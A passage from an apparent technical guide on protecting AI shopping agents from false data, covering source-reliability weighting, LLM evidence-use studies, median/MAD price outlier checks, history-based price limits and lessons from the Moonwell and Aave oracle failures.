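A developer could also show a language model all the conflicting values and ask it to choose. Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026) tried this on the same 2011 flight data in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of returned values that are right with the share of true values that the method finds. Choosing the most common value scored 0.79, and a reliability-weighted vote scored 0.82. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 0.91 with the best of 16 prompts and 0.84 with the worst.

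Part of the model's advantage came from recognising the same time in different formats, which ordinary code can also do before a vote. The model probably didn't rely on remembered timetables, since its best score fell only to 0.90 when the researchers replaced the flight numbers with meaningless codes. But the results depended heavily on the model. With the prompt that worked best for GPT-4o-mini, the larger GPT-4o scored 0.81 and a Claude Sonnet model scored 0.34.

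Models may also ignore a source's record even when they understand it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models fictional scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the records and measured how much the models' choices changed.

The simple formula gives these sources accuracies of 0.8 and 0.5. With only two possible answers, a source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, because ln 1 = 0. A model that followed the formula would therefore always choose the more accurate source, and its choices would change by 100 percentage points after the swap.

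GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by exactly 100 points. GPT-5.4 also identified the better source every time, but its choices changed by only 6.3 points. Claude Opus 4.7's changed by 33.0 points, and Qwen3.8-27B's didn't change at all. Restating the evidence and adding a rule for weighing it raised the change from 1.0 and 4.6 points to about 65 in two other Qwen models, but made almost no difference in a smaller one. A harness that calculates the weights itself doesn't depend on which model the developer uses.

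Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that 13 open-weight models generally preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media users, but that repeating the less credible information could reverse this preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, but developers who use a model through an API often can't retrain it.

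Some models discount repetition when it is clear that two reports have the same origin. In tests by Zhang, Jiang and Lu, a second speaker changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 5.7 points when relaying the same evidence and by 58.7 points when giving separate evidence. But a shopping agent usually has to work out which websites share an origin. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proposes using code to group records by origin before the model reads them, so that repeated copies add no weight.

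An earlier method, RobustRAG (2024), limited the influence of each source without estimating its accuracy. A model answered the question separately from each retrieved passage, and code kept the keywords that appeared in enough answers. An attacker could therefore control the result only by corrupting more than a few passages.

Newer systems use reliability to decide what the model reads. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the query by a reliability score for its source. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) updates such scores after every query. Asking a model to judge reliability without a record of past accuracy may achieve little. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), having a model rate the documents' trustworthiness raised its score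 on a test of truthful answers from 85.03 to only 85.19.

### Short records and uneven accuracy

The simple record score gives unknown sources too much influence. A website with no record scores 0.5, which gives it a weight of 2.30 when there are ten possible false values. Three new websites would have a combined weight of 6.91 and outvote the product database, so someone could change the result by registering three domains. The harness can prevent this by checking several of a source's values before giving it a vote.

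It can also use a cautious estimate of accuracy. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the checks, a shop that was right in two of three has a 5% chance of an accuracy below about 0.25. For the database, which was right in 94 of 98, that threshold is about 0.91. With these estimates, the database has a weight of about 4.6 and the three shops have a combined weight of 3.6, so the database outweighs them even if they are independent. If each shop had scored 0.6 over 98 checks, the shops would still outweigh the database, with a combined weight of about 7.1.

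A single score for a source can also hide large differences between fields. Li and colleagues found that the website FlightAware often gave the wrong scheduled arrival time, although in one example it had the right departure time. Keeping separate scores for each field raised the share of correct flight values from 86.6% to 95.6%. Similarly, a shop selling the monitor might know its own delivery times but copy the technical specifications carelessly. But separate scores spread the same number of checks over more fields, so each score is based on fewer checks.

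A source's accuracy can also change over time. One stock website in the study stopped updating its data on 1 June 2011 and was right about only 6% of values in July. A long record of good data would have hidden this at first, so recent checks should count more than old ones.

### Coordinated sites and rewritten copies

Someone who controls several websites can post the same false value, such as a wrong model number, on all of them. They can also use a language model to reword the product page for each site so that the text doesn't match. Comparing values can still expose the copies, because the false value has to stay the same for the deception to work. But the harness needs several items to compare, and sites with only one product page each don't provide them.

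The operator can also add differences on purpose. In the earlier example, a shared mistake multiplied the odds of copying by 20, while each disagreement divided them by 5. Two disagreements about unimportant details would more than cancel one shared mistake. Those disagreements would lower the websites' accuracy records only if the harness checked the details.

Websites can share mistakes even if their owners have never heard of each other. If several shops use the same language model to fill in missing specifications, they may publish the same invented number. The harness might then classify the shops as having copied each other. This would be inaccurate but would lead to the right decision, since the number has only one origin.

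A small set of known answers is the best protection against a misleading majority. When Li and colleagues gave the fusion methods each website's measured accuracy, every method did better on the flight data than choosing the most common value. With 20 labelled questions, Berti-Equille could pick a single agent that was more accurate than any of the combined methods on three of the four benchmarks. A developer could check each source against 20 manufacturers' data sheets before giving it a vote. Each delivery adds another known answer, because the label on the monitor's box shows which sources had the right model number.

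## Comparing one offer with other merchants' prices

Shops can honestly charge different prices for the same monitor, so comparing one offer with the others only tests whether its price is plausible. If most shops charge about €259, a price of €24.90 is almost certainly an error. A price of €219 could be a bargain, an error or a lie, and an agent can't tell which from the other shops' prices.

The harness matches the product across merchants, converts the offers to one basis, gathers enough of them, and measures how far each price is from the centre of the group. Mistakes in matching and conversion can cause larger errors than a poor choice of formula.

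### Matching the product

The harness should first compare the 13-digit product numbers under the barcodes, because shops that sell the same item normally use the same number. If a page doesn't give one, the harness can use the brand and model number, as long as code compares every character, since the 275H and the 275S differ only in the last character. As a last resort, a language model can compare the descriptions and label them "same", "different" or "unsure". Only offers marked "same" should enter the price comparison.

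The harness has to check the condition and contents of each offer as well as the product number. A seller may list a refurbished monitor under the number of the new one, or include a wall mount and charge for both.

Poorly matched offers cause false alarms. According to The News International, BeSeenByAI's researchers checked 38 price disagreements by hand and found that 23 involved prices for different plans, billing periods or businesses.

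Matching is harder if the user describes a need instead of naming a product. *WebMall* (2025), a benchmark in which agents shop across several simulated stores, includes tasks that ask for the cheapest product meeting a vague description. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, notes that the agent must first find the right set of products and then pick the lowest price. That set is too broad for checking whether a price is plausible. If the user wants a compact keyboard, €20 and €120 may both be fair prices for different models. The harness should compare each keyboard's price only with other offers for the same model.

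### Converting to one basis

The harness then works out what the user would pay for one unit:

comparable price = (listed price + delivery − discount) × (1 + tax rate not yet included) × exchange rate ÷ number of units

Six honest offers for the monitor might look like this:

| What the shop lists | Conversion | Comparable price |
|---|---|---|
| €249 with tax and delivery | none | €249 |
| €214.29 before 19% tax, free delivery | × 1.19 | €255 |
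| €249 plus €10 delivery | + 10 | €259 |
| £190 before 19% import tax, free delivery | × 1.19 × 1.16 (an assumed exchange rate) | €262 |
| €538 for two monitors | ÷ 2 | €269 |
| €299 with a €20 coupon | − 20 | €279 |

Some of these conversions depend on the user. The harness should subtract the coupon only if the user can redeem it. If the user needs only one monitor, the price for two is useful as a reference but not as an offer.

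An agent that decides which details to look up may skip ones it needs. In Tool-Lab, the simulated shop from Wadi and Ma's coffee experiment, a charge for each lookup cut choices of the lowest unit price from 89% to 29% when the goal was vague. According to Market Business News, the models often skipped the cents as well as the package weight, because Tool-Lab kept dollars and cents in separate fields. Real shops don't do this, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field, though models could still skip the weight.

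An agent can fail a task because it lacks a single lookup tool. In *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), agents succeeded on 67% of tasks when they had all the lookup tools a task required and on 24% when they lacked one. Agents with a missing tool made fewer calls, 5.0 on average instead of 6.6, but this was a small benefit compared with the drop in success.

More lookups don't guarantee a better result. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026) had agents estimate the cost of chemicals by identifying each one, fetching supplier quotes, choosing suitable pack sizes and adding up the total. Models that made almost no tool calls almost always failed, but among the others, extra calls didn't necessarily improve the estimate. A developer should therefore fix the list of required fields in code. If the harness can't find an offer's pack size or tax treatment, it should leave that offer out of the reference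 prices.

### Gathering the offers

Many shops block automated visitors. For *Agentic Commerce*, Juodis (2026) requested product pages from ten US retailers. An agent that identified itself as one got product data from two of them, and a client that closely imitated a browser got it from five. At those rates, a harness would have to try about 35 shops to collect seven offers in the first case and 14 in the second. The test was small, with one request per page from a connection in India. Its publisher, Decodo, sells web-scraping services.

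Some of the failures produced no error. One retailer returned a success code with a page meant to block bots. Another listed one product at both 8,196 Indian rupees and 81.99 US dollars at the same time, so a harness that assumed dollars could have recorded a price 100 times too high.

A shared catalogue avoids many of these problems. In October 2026, Shopify opened Shop MCP, which lets agents search more than a billion products without an API key. But a long list of results may come from very few merchants. In a test described in Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog*, one store supplied all 20 results for "scented candle". The harness should count each merchant once and treat shops that copy prices from a common feed as one source.

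The reference price also depends on where the harness looks for offers. The research firm Product Rise ran the same searches in Google's AI Mode and regular Google Search. When a product appeared in both, its price in AI Mode was 21.6% higher on average, and the main seller was different nearly half the time, according to Digital Trends' *Google's AI Mode shows the same products at higher prices*. Google said it had not verified the study and that both services use the same product data. If a harness took its reference prices from a place where they ran 21.6% higher, the monitor would seem to cost €315, and an ordinary €249 offer would look like a 21% discount.

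*Paying to Know* (2026) suggests that an agent should stop buying data once the next piece is worth less than it costs. In a plausibility check, another offer is worth fetching only if it could change the decision. A few more offers near €259 wouldn't make €24.90 plausible, so the harness can stop searching. A price close to the limit justifies a longer search.

### The median and the median absolute deviation

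Suppose the harness has the six honest offers and Record A's misread price of €24.90. It can now measure how unusual each price is:

1. It sorts the prices: 24.90, 249, 255, 259, 262, 269 and 279. The middle one, 259, is the median.
2. It calculates each price's distance from the median: 234.10, 10, 4, 0, 3, 10 and 20.
3. It sorts these distances: 0, 3, 4, 10, 10, 20 and 234.10. The middle one, 10, is the median absolute deviation, or MAD.
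4. It gives each price a score of 0.6745 × (price − median) / MAD.

In a bell-shaped distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so multiplying by 0.6745 makes the score roughly a number of standard deviations. Record A's score is 0.6745 × (24.90 − 259) / 10, or about −15.8. The harness flags it because the score is beyond the usual cut-off of 3.5 in either direction.

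If Record B's €219 replaces the €24.90, the median stays at 259 and the MAD at 10. The score is 0.6745 × (219 − 259) / 10, or about −2.7, which passes. Both sellers also charge €5.90 for delivery, but including it changes the scores only to about −15.4 for the €24.90 offer and −2.3 for the €219 offer. The lowest price that passes is about €207.

The mean and standard deviation work much worse here. The €24.90 offer pulls the mean down to €228 and inflates the standard deviation to €90, so its score is only −2.25. A more extreme error would barely change the score, because it would increase the standard deviation too. Among n values, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, and for seven offers that limit is 2.27. A harness with a cut-off of 3.5 would need at least 15 offers before it could flag anything.

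The median and MAD resist a few bad values, but they can't correct for missing conversions. If the harness didn't adjust for currencies, taxes, delivery, coupons and pack sizes, it would compare 24.90 with 190, 214.29, 249, 249, 299 and 538. The median would be 249 and the MAD 50, so Record A would score −3.0 and pass.

If more than half of the shops charge the same price, such as four of seven charging €259, the median absolute deviation (MAD) is zero and the harness can't divide by it. The harness needs a minimum spread, such as 3% of the median, so that it doesn't treat a difference of €1 as extreme.

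### Too few offers

With only a few offers, the result depends heavily on which pages happened to load. Suppose the harness has Record B, at €219, and two other offers. If the others are €255 and €259, the MAD is €4 and Record B scores −6.1. If they are €249 and €279, the MAD is €30 and Record B scores −0.7.

Even with seven offers, the result can depend on whether the suspect price is counted among them. The calculation above included it. If the harness instead compares €219 with the other six prices, the median is €260.50, the MAD is €7 and the score is −4.0, so Record B would fail the check. A developer has to choose one of these methods and set the cut-off to suit it.

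When there are few offers, the harness can keep the median but replace the MAD with a spread measured for that type of product. For a handmade item, or a product that only one shop sells, there may be no other offers to compare it with, so the harness has to rely on other evidence, such as the product's own price history.

### When several offers are false

Fake shops can also outnumber honest ones in the sample. In the table below, fake shops listing the monitor for €119 to €125 replace honest offers one at a time.

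| False offers | All seven offers | Median | MAD | Score of the €119 offer | Score of the cheapest honest offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119, 249, 255, 259, 262, 269, 279 | 259 | 10 | −9.4 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 119, 121, 249, 259, 262, 269, 279 | 259 | 10 | −9.4 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 119, 121, 124, 249, 259, 269, 279 | 249 | 30 | −2.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 119, 121, 124, 125, 259, 269, 279 | 125 | 6 | −0.7 | +15.1 |

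With three false offers, the median is still an honest shop's price, but the MAD has tripled, so the check accepts the fake offers. A simple additional rule, such as flagging any price below 60% of the median, would catch them. With four false offers, the check accepts the fake shops and flags every honest one as far too expensive.

The most detailed evidence on how far dishonest reporters can move a median comes from cryptocurrency. Programs on a blockchain can't look up outside prices, so services called oracles supply them. *Validity Is Not Enough* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026) studies Chainlink, the largest such service. For the price of ether in US dollars, 31 computers each report a figure, and Chainlink uses the median. Its design assumes that at most ten of them are dishonest.

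Ten dishonest reporters can't push the median outside the range of the honest reports. If all ten report an absurdly high price, they take the top ten places, but the median is in 16th place, which still belongs to an honest reporter. The median works well against gross errors. In one round in Chainlink's records, two reporters gave a price of about 27 billion dollars while the others gave between $3,861.71 and $3,891.84. The mean would have been well over a billion dollars, but the median was unaffected.

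But honest reports can be far apart. The widest spread that Zhai and colleagues found, during a sharp market move, was from $3,076.76 to $3,510.31, or 13.13% of the median. They also simulated ten dishonest reporters in each of 72,711 past rounds. The average shift in a round's median, taken across the reporters' possible positions, was as high as 3.57%, but it was about 0.5% or less in 99% of rounds.

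The damage was greater if the computer that collected the reports was also dishonest. It could discard the ten lowest reports and claim they had never arrived. The median of the remaining 21 would then be the highest honest report. The shift reached 8.47%, although it was below 1.6% in 99% of rounds. For a shopping agent, the collector is the catalogue or search service that selects the offers the harness receives. That service could raise the median by leaving out cheaper shops, without changing any prices.

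In a further simulation, cutting the number of dishonest reporters from ten to five out of 31 reduced the largest upward shift from 7.85% to 1.96%. Chainlink chooses its reporters, but almost anyone can open an online shop. A harness should therefore calculate the median and MAD only from shops that have passed admission control, then test unfamiliar shops against those figures. Even a hundred new fake shops would then have no effect on the limit.

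### How far apart honest prices are

The right cut-off depends on how much honest prices normally vary, which economists call price dispersion. Online prices for the same product still differ, even though they are easy to compare. *Price setting in online markets* (Gorodnichenko and colleagues, 2018) examined listings for about 50,000 products in each of the US and the UK from 2010 to 2012. The highest price for a product was on average 1.65 times the lowest in the US and 1.52 times in the UK. At those ratios, if the cheapest shop sold the monitor for €219, the most expensive would charge €361 or €333.

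Newer data from Germany show a similar spread. In *Price Dispersion Puzzle*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Vasic (2025) collected 5.66 million prices for 170,633 electronic products from the comparison site Idealo. The standard deviation was about 16–17% of the average price, for cheap and expensive products alike. A cut-off for electronics should therefore be a percentage rather than a fixed number of euros. A separate cut-off for each product category would be better, because categories differed widely in how fast the spread grew with price.

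These figures may overstate how much honest prices vary. Vasic notes that Idealo can't guarantee it has no fake shops, and that such shops have a reason to post many low prices. Wrong matches and one-off errors would also widen the measured spread. Lengow, which sells software to online merchants, gives a lower figure in *Same product, different price*. It found differences of up to 135% between European retailers, but described a gap of 10–12% between the cheapest and most expensive seller as normal. The six honest offers for the monitor range from €249 to €279, a gap of 12%.

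Vasic's results imply that prices for a €259 product have a standard deviation of about 16.4%, or €42. The table shows the effect different cut-offs would have if prices followed a bell curve with that spread.

| Cut-off | Lowest price that passes | Chance of flagging at least one of 20 honest offers as too low |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | €110 | 0.5% |
| 3 | €132 | 2.7% |
| 2 | €174 | 37% |
| 0.9 | €221 | 98% |

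With a cut-off of 3.5, the check would catch the €24.90 price but miss a fake shop at €124. A cut-off of 3 would catch both, with few false alarms. The developer could catch Record B only by setting the cut-off so low that nearly every search would flag an honest shop.

Real false-alarm rates are probably higher at the stricter end of the table. Vasic cites a study of US household purchases, which found that prices have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. The number of offers also affects the false-alarm rate, because an agent looking for a bargain always picks from the low end. With this spread, the cheapest of 20 honest offers would cost about €180 on average, so €219 wouldn't be unusual.

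Some shops are also cheaper than others across their whole range. In the study by Gorodnichenko and colleagues, consistent differences between sellers accounted for 25–30% of the price dispersion in the US and about 40% in the UK. If a shop usually charges 10% less than the median, a monitor priced 15% below the median is only slightly cheaper than usual for that shop.

### Acting on the gap

The harness should first treat an outlier as its own error. It can extract the price again by another method, then recheck the product number, currency and tax. For Record A, this would show that the page lists "249,00 €". The harness should check very high prices the same way. The agent won't buy a monitor recorded at €24,900, but correcting the record may show that it is the best offer.

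If the low price survives these checks, the harness should keep the offer out of the ranking until other evidence supports it. Giving the model a warning isn't enough. In November 2026, Search Engine Journal published a test in which nine models shopped for Christmas presents. One listing in each set of ten was a fake with a perfect rating, priced at a fifth to a quarter of the others. The models expressed suspicion 315 times but still bought the fake in 137 of those cases. When asked for the best value, they bought it in 53% of trips, compared with 19% when the request stated no preference. Claude Opus never bought it in 360 trips, so the choice of model matters. A single author ran the test, and the listings were invented.

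Code would have caught these fakes easily, because a price 75–80% below the rest is more than four standard deviations low, even with the wide spread that Vasic found for electronics. In *Strategic Buying Agents*, Fu and Hu (2026) reached a similar conclusion about dividing the work. Using price histories for 367 Amazon products, they found that language models were better at choosing a purchasing rule and setting its inputs than at deciding directly whether to buy or wait.

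Holding low-priced offers will make the user miss some genuine bargains. Suppose a shop is clearing its stock and sells the monitor for €199. Its offer scores about −4 against the six honest offers, so the harness holds it, although the next cheapest offer is €249. The risk is worth taking if the chance of non-delivery is below 50/249, or about 20%, by the same calculation as for the unlisted shop at €239. Many established shops would meet that standard easily, so the harness should release the offer if the seller has a good record, though the user may still miss the sale because of the delay.

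Dishonest sellers can avoid the check by looking up the same prices and staying within the normal spread. In the example with seven offers, any price above €207 passes, but if the cheapest honest shop charges €249, a false price of €248 is enough to win the order.

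## Limits on how far a value may depart from its history

A harness can also compare a price with its earlier values, which works even if only one shop sells the product. If a shop charged €249 for the monitor yesterday, a reading of €24.90 today is suspicious whatever other shops charge.

The developer has to decide whose history to use. A shop's own past prices are the closest comparison, but a new seller has none. Record B's seller opened its marketplace account three weeks ago and may never have listed the monitor before. For such a seller, the harness can use the product's history, such as the daily median price across shops that have passed admission control. It shouldn't use the crossed-out "former price" on the product page, because the seller writes that too.

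### Limits on a single price

The table shows four anomaly bounds for the monitor. In the formulas, p is the new price. The last accepted price and the median of the past 30 days are both €259, and the lowest price of the past 90 days is €239.

| Bound | A price passes if | Lowest price that passes | Record B at €219 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 130 ≤ p ≤ 520 | €130 | passes |
| Change since the last accepted price | 0.9 ≤ p / last price ≤ 1/0.9 | €233.10 | flagged |
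| Rolling window around the median | 0.6745 × \|p − median\| / MAD ≤ 3.5 | €218.68 | passes |
| Rolling window above the lowest price | p ≥ 0.9 × lowest price in the window | €215.10 | passes |

All four catch the €24.90 price in Record A. Fixed limits need no history and are easy to inspect, but they have to be wide and they go out of date. If the monitor loses 2% of its value each month, a correct price will fall below €130 in just under three years.

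A limit on change can be much tighter because it follows the price. But it should widen with the time since the harness last read the price, since a 15% fall is more surprising after a day than after two months. If daily changes are independent, the typical total change grows with the square root of the number of days. A 10% limit on falls over one day then becomes about 27% over nine days. This is only a rough guide, because shop prices tend to stay still and then jump.

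A rolling window compares the new price with several earlier ones, so a single bad reading has little influence. The third row applies the median and MAD to past prices, again with a minimum spread of 3% of the median, because many shops keep a price unchanged for weeks. Record B passes this check by 32 cents. The last row allows for past sales, and a longer window would include more of them.

### Why ratios suit prices

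A €10 limit on price changes would allow a €5 cable to triple in price but would flag a 2% change in the price of a €900 laptop. A percentage limit treats both products alike.

Percentage changes are not symmetric. A price that falls by 50% has to rise by 100% to recover. A misplaced decimal point can turn €249 into €2.49, a fall of 99%, or into €24,900, a rise of 9,900%. A limit of 100% in both directions would never flag a fall, because no price can fall by more than 100%.

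The logarithm of the ratio, ln(new price / old price), removes this problem. It is −0.69 when a price halves and +0.69 when it doubles. The logarithmic changes for seven days also add up to the change for the week.

Ratios don't suit every value. A stock level can legitimately drop from 40 to zero overnight, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. For delivery dates, the harness should measure the change in days.

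### Comparing changes across many products

If the pound falls against the euro, every product in a British shop becomes cheaper for the user, and a limit on change may flag them all. Statistical offices face a similar problem when they check survey returns from thousands of businesses whose figures rise and fall together. Hidiroglou and Berthelot published a method for this in 1986, which D'Orazio, in *HBmethod function*, documents for users of the programming language R. It looks for products whose change differs from the typical change:

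1. Divide each product's new price by its old price to get a ratio rᵢ, and find the median ratio, r_M.
2. Give each product a score sᵢ. If rᵢ is at least r_M, then sᵢ = rᵢ / r_M − 1. If it is lower, then sᵢ = 1 − r_M / rᵢ. A ratio twice the median scores +1, and a ratio half the median scores −1.
3. Multiply the score by the size of the price: Eᵢ = sᵢ × max(old price, new price)ᵘ. The exponent u is between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives expensive products more weight.
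4. Find the median of these effects, E_M, and their lower and upper quartiles, E_Q1 and E_Q3. Flag any product whose effect is outside the range from E_M − c × max(E_M − E_Q1, |a × E_M|) to E_M + c × max(E_Q3 − E_M, |a × E_M|).

The constant c sets the width of the range, and a, which is usually small, can stop it from becoming too narrow. The next table shows the method applied to a British shop after a fall in the pound, with prices in euros, u = 0.5 and c = 4.

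| Product | Old price | New price | Ratio | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 5.00 | 4.23 | 0.846 | −0.20 |
| Mouse | 25.00 | 23.25 | 0.930 | 0.05 |
| Keyboard | 60.00 | 55.20 | 0.920 | 0 |
| Webcam | 70.00 | 63.70 | 0.910 | −0.09 |
| Headset | 80.00 | 74.40 | 0.930 | 0.10 |
| Speaker | 120.00 | 112.80 | 0.940 | 0.24 |
| Printer | 150.00 | 136.50 | 0.910 | −0.13 |
| Monitor | 259.00 | 219.00 | 0.846 | −1.42 |
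| Laptop | 900.00 | 837.00 | 0.930 | 0.33 |

The permitted range is −0.54 to 0.39, so the method flags only the monitor. The cable fell by almost the same percentage but passes because the amount of money is smaller. Setting u = 0 would make the method ignore size and flag both. A simple 5% limit on change would have flagged all nine products.

*Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that the method works poorly when many ratios are identical. If a shop cuts nearly every price by exactly 20%, the median effect and both quartiles are zero. The permitted range then has no width, and a product whose price fell by 19.8% because of rounding fails the check. The article suggests replacing the quartiles with the 10th and 90th percentiles. A developer could also set a minimum width.

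Comparing each product's ratio with the median doesn't catch an error that affects every product equally. Suppose the harness misreads the exchange rate as 0.116 instead of 1.16. Every British price drops by 90%, the median ratio drops with them, and no product stands out. The harness should put a separate limit on the median ratio.

### Slow drift

A limit on change has a serious weakness if each accepted price becomes the reference for the next. With a limit of 10% a day, a false price can fall from €259 to about €124 in a week without failing a check. A seller who wants to advertise the monitor at €219 can pass the check by listing it at €233.10 the day before.

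Changing the monitor's price in steps costs a dishonest seller very little, since nobody has to buy it at the intermediate prices. This works less well when the limit is based on the product's price history across many shops, because one seller can't move the median.

The harness can limit drift in several ways:

- **A fixed anchor.** The harness also compares each price with one it has verified independently, such as the amount paid in a completed order. If the anchor is €259 and the limit is 25%, any price below €194.25 fails. In the example, this stops the drift on the third day.
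- **A cumulative limit.** The harness restricts the total change over 30 days as well as the change each day. Because logarithmic changes add up, it only has to compare today's price with the one from 30 days ago. A cumulative limit of 20% rejects anything below €207.20, which also stops the drift on the third day.
- **A slower reference.** If the daily limit is 10% below the median of the past 30 days, false prices have to fill about half the window before the median moves. Getting down to €124 would then take more than three months.

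An anchor needs to be renewed regularly. If the monitor's genuine price fell 2% a month, it would be about €191 after 15 months and would fail the 25% limit. The harness should renew the anchor from completed purchases or other verified prices, since using prices that were merely accepted would allow the drift again.

### The Moonwell price error

In February 2026, a missing price limit contributed to large losses at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service. Its borrowers deposit tokens as collateral. If the collateral's reported value falls too far, anyone may repay part of the loan and take some of the collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. Automated programs watch for these opportunities.

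One of the tokens that Moonwell accepted was cbETH, which represents ether held by the exchange Coinbase to earn rewards. Its price in dollars requires one multiplication:

cbETH price in dollars = cbETH price in ether × ether price in dollars

On 15 February, Moonwell activated a new configuration that left out the second factor, the dollar price of ether. According to Moonwell's report, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the price feed then valued cbETH at about $1.12, using its price in ether, instead of roughly $2,200. A liquidator could therefore repay about a dollar of debt and receive a token worth $2,200. Liquidators took 1,096 cbETH, leaving Moonwell with $1.78 million of bad debt, or loans that no longer had enough collateral.

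Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous trade account, reports that liquidations began in the same block of transactions as the change. Other users used the false price to borrow cbETH against very little collateral. Moonwell's risk manager noticed the error after four minutes and restricted new borrowing, but liquidations continued. Correcting the feed required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days. Moonwell later counted net losses of about $2.68 million for roughly 181 borrowers, according to MPost's *Moonwell Introduces Recovery Plan And DAO Consolidation Strategy After Oracle Misconfiguration Incident* (2026).

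Almost any of the bounds above, such as a fixed minimum of $500 or a 90% limit on change, would have caught the error, because the price had fallen by 99.95%. Rekt notes that the new code, which Claude Opus 4.6 co-wrote, included a test that the price was above zero. That test works like schema validation, and $1.12 passes it. Human reviewers also missed the error.

The bound would have had to run before liquidators could use the price, because a warning four minutes later was too late. It would also have needed a price from before the change to compare against. A new component that starts with an empty history may accept its first reading as normal, so a harness should store past prices separately from the code that reads them.

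Moonwell had also needed a maximum price three months earlier, in November 2025, when a feed valued one wrsETH token at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. An attacker began borrowing against the token within 30 seconds and left almost $3.7 million of bad debt, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*.

### What to do after a breach

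When a price breaks a limit, the harness can reject it, keep the last good price, pause, or look for corroboration.

Rejecting the price is the simplest response, but it can permanently block a correct price. If a shop cuts the monitor's price from €259 to €199 for good, every new reading breaks the 10% limit, so the reference stays at €259. The harness could accept the new price after several consistent readings, but a dishonest seller can also repeat a false price for several days. Evidence from elsewhere, such as similar cuts at other shops, is a better reason to reset the reference.

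**Keeping the last good price** would have worked for Moonwell, because the true price of cbETH had barely changed. It fails when the market moves. If a shortage raises the monitor's price to €299 and the harness keeps using €259, the agent may choose an offer that no longer exists. In a lending service, using an old price during a crash lets people borrow against collateral that has lost its value.

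An old value can also cause harm when the harness combines it with a new one. In March 2025, a price feed updated the values of cbETH and ether at different times, which briefly distorted the ratio between them. Three borrowers on the lending service Morpho lost collateral in liquidations totalling about 14 ether. A review of the incident, posted in a forum thread titled *PYTH CBETH price feed is easily manipulated, resulted in me losing $33000*, found a timing mismatch and no manipulation. A harness that keeps yesterday's exchange rate should therefore avoid combining it with today's foreign price.

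**Pausing** prevents an immediate mistake, but the user may lose a flight or a limited offer while the agent waits. The pause also has to cover the harmful action. Moonwell's restriction on borrowing in February did not stop liquidations. In August 2026, an attacker manipulated the price of MAMO, a thinly traded token that Moonwell accepted as collateral, and Moonwell again stopped new borrowing. Security firms put the losses at around $8.7 million, according to The Block's *Moonwell investigates lending market issue on Base* (2026). A shopping harness should usually pause only the suspicious offer, so that one seller's odd price doesn't block the whole search.

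Corroboration can distinguish a real change from an error, but it takes time and requires an independent source. If a purchase can wait, the harness can hold the offer and check whether other shops have changed their prices too. If it finds no corroboration by a set deadline, it should exclude the offer.

### When a limit caused the losses

A harness could also replace an extreme price with the nearest permitted one. This is called clamping, and it contributed to about $26 million of wrongful liquidations at Aave, another lending service, on 10 March 2026. The price in question was the exchange rate between wstETH and stETH, two tokens that represent ether earning rewards. The rate normally rises slowly as the rewards build up, so Aave capped its growth to stop attackers from inflating it:

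maximum rate = reference rate × (1 + maximum yearly growth × years since the reference date)

If the reported rate exceeded the maximum, Aave used the maximum instead. Chaos Labs, which ran the system for updating the maximum, explains in *Post-Mortem* how this went wrong. The system tried to set the reference rate to 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier. But another safety limit allowed the reference rate to rise by only 3% every three days, so it rose from 1.1572 to only 1.1919. The reference date had no such limit, so it moved to seven days earlier as planned.

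The formula now applied seven days of growth to a rate that was too low, and produced a maximum of about 1.1939, while the true rate was about 1.229. Aave therefore undervalued wstETH by about 2.85%, which was enough to trigger liquidations for borrowers close to their limits. Liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. Aave had no bad debt, and The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reports that compensation for the borrowers was under way.

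Chaos Labs attributes the losses to a configuration error and maintains that the cap's design was sound. LlamaRisk, another company that monitors risk for Aave, adds in its *Post-Mortem* that a newly deployed automated agent made the update, and calls for better testing and oversight of such systems. Before the new maximum took effect, a simple check could have compared it with the current rate. If the maximum is below a rate that was acceptable moments earlier, the maximum itself may be wrong.

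Clamping also creates a value that no source reported. If the monitor's price rises to €299 and the harness records the highest permitted price, €287.78, it will compare an offer that no shop has made. A shopping harness should flag the price without changing it.

### Choosing the limit

According to *Survey Methodology* (2015), lecture notes from the University of Helsinki, narrower limits in official statistics should improve the data but require more editing, and the benefit depends on how well someone can correct the suspicious values.

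The best limit can change from one day to the next. Suppose a harness reads 1,000 prices, of which 20 are wrong. Each missed error costs €40, and each false alarm costs €2 of an employee's time.

| Fall that triggers a check | Errors missed | False alarms, ordinary day | False alarms, sale day | Cost, ordinary day | Cost, sale day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 40 | 400 | €160 | €880 |
| 10% | 4 | 20 | 300 | €200 | €760 |
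| 20% | 7 | 6 | 120 | €292 | €520 |
| 50% | 11 | 1 | 5 | €442 | €450 |

The 5% limit is cheapest on an ordinary day, and the 50% limit is cheapest on a sale day. If an automatic check could settle each false alarm for 5 cents, the 5% limit would be cheapest on both days, at €82 and €100 respectively. A developer can therefore afford tighter limits if a cheap automatic check examines each alarm first.

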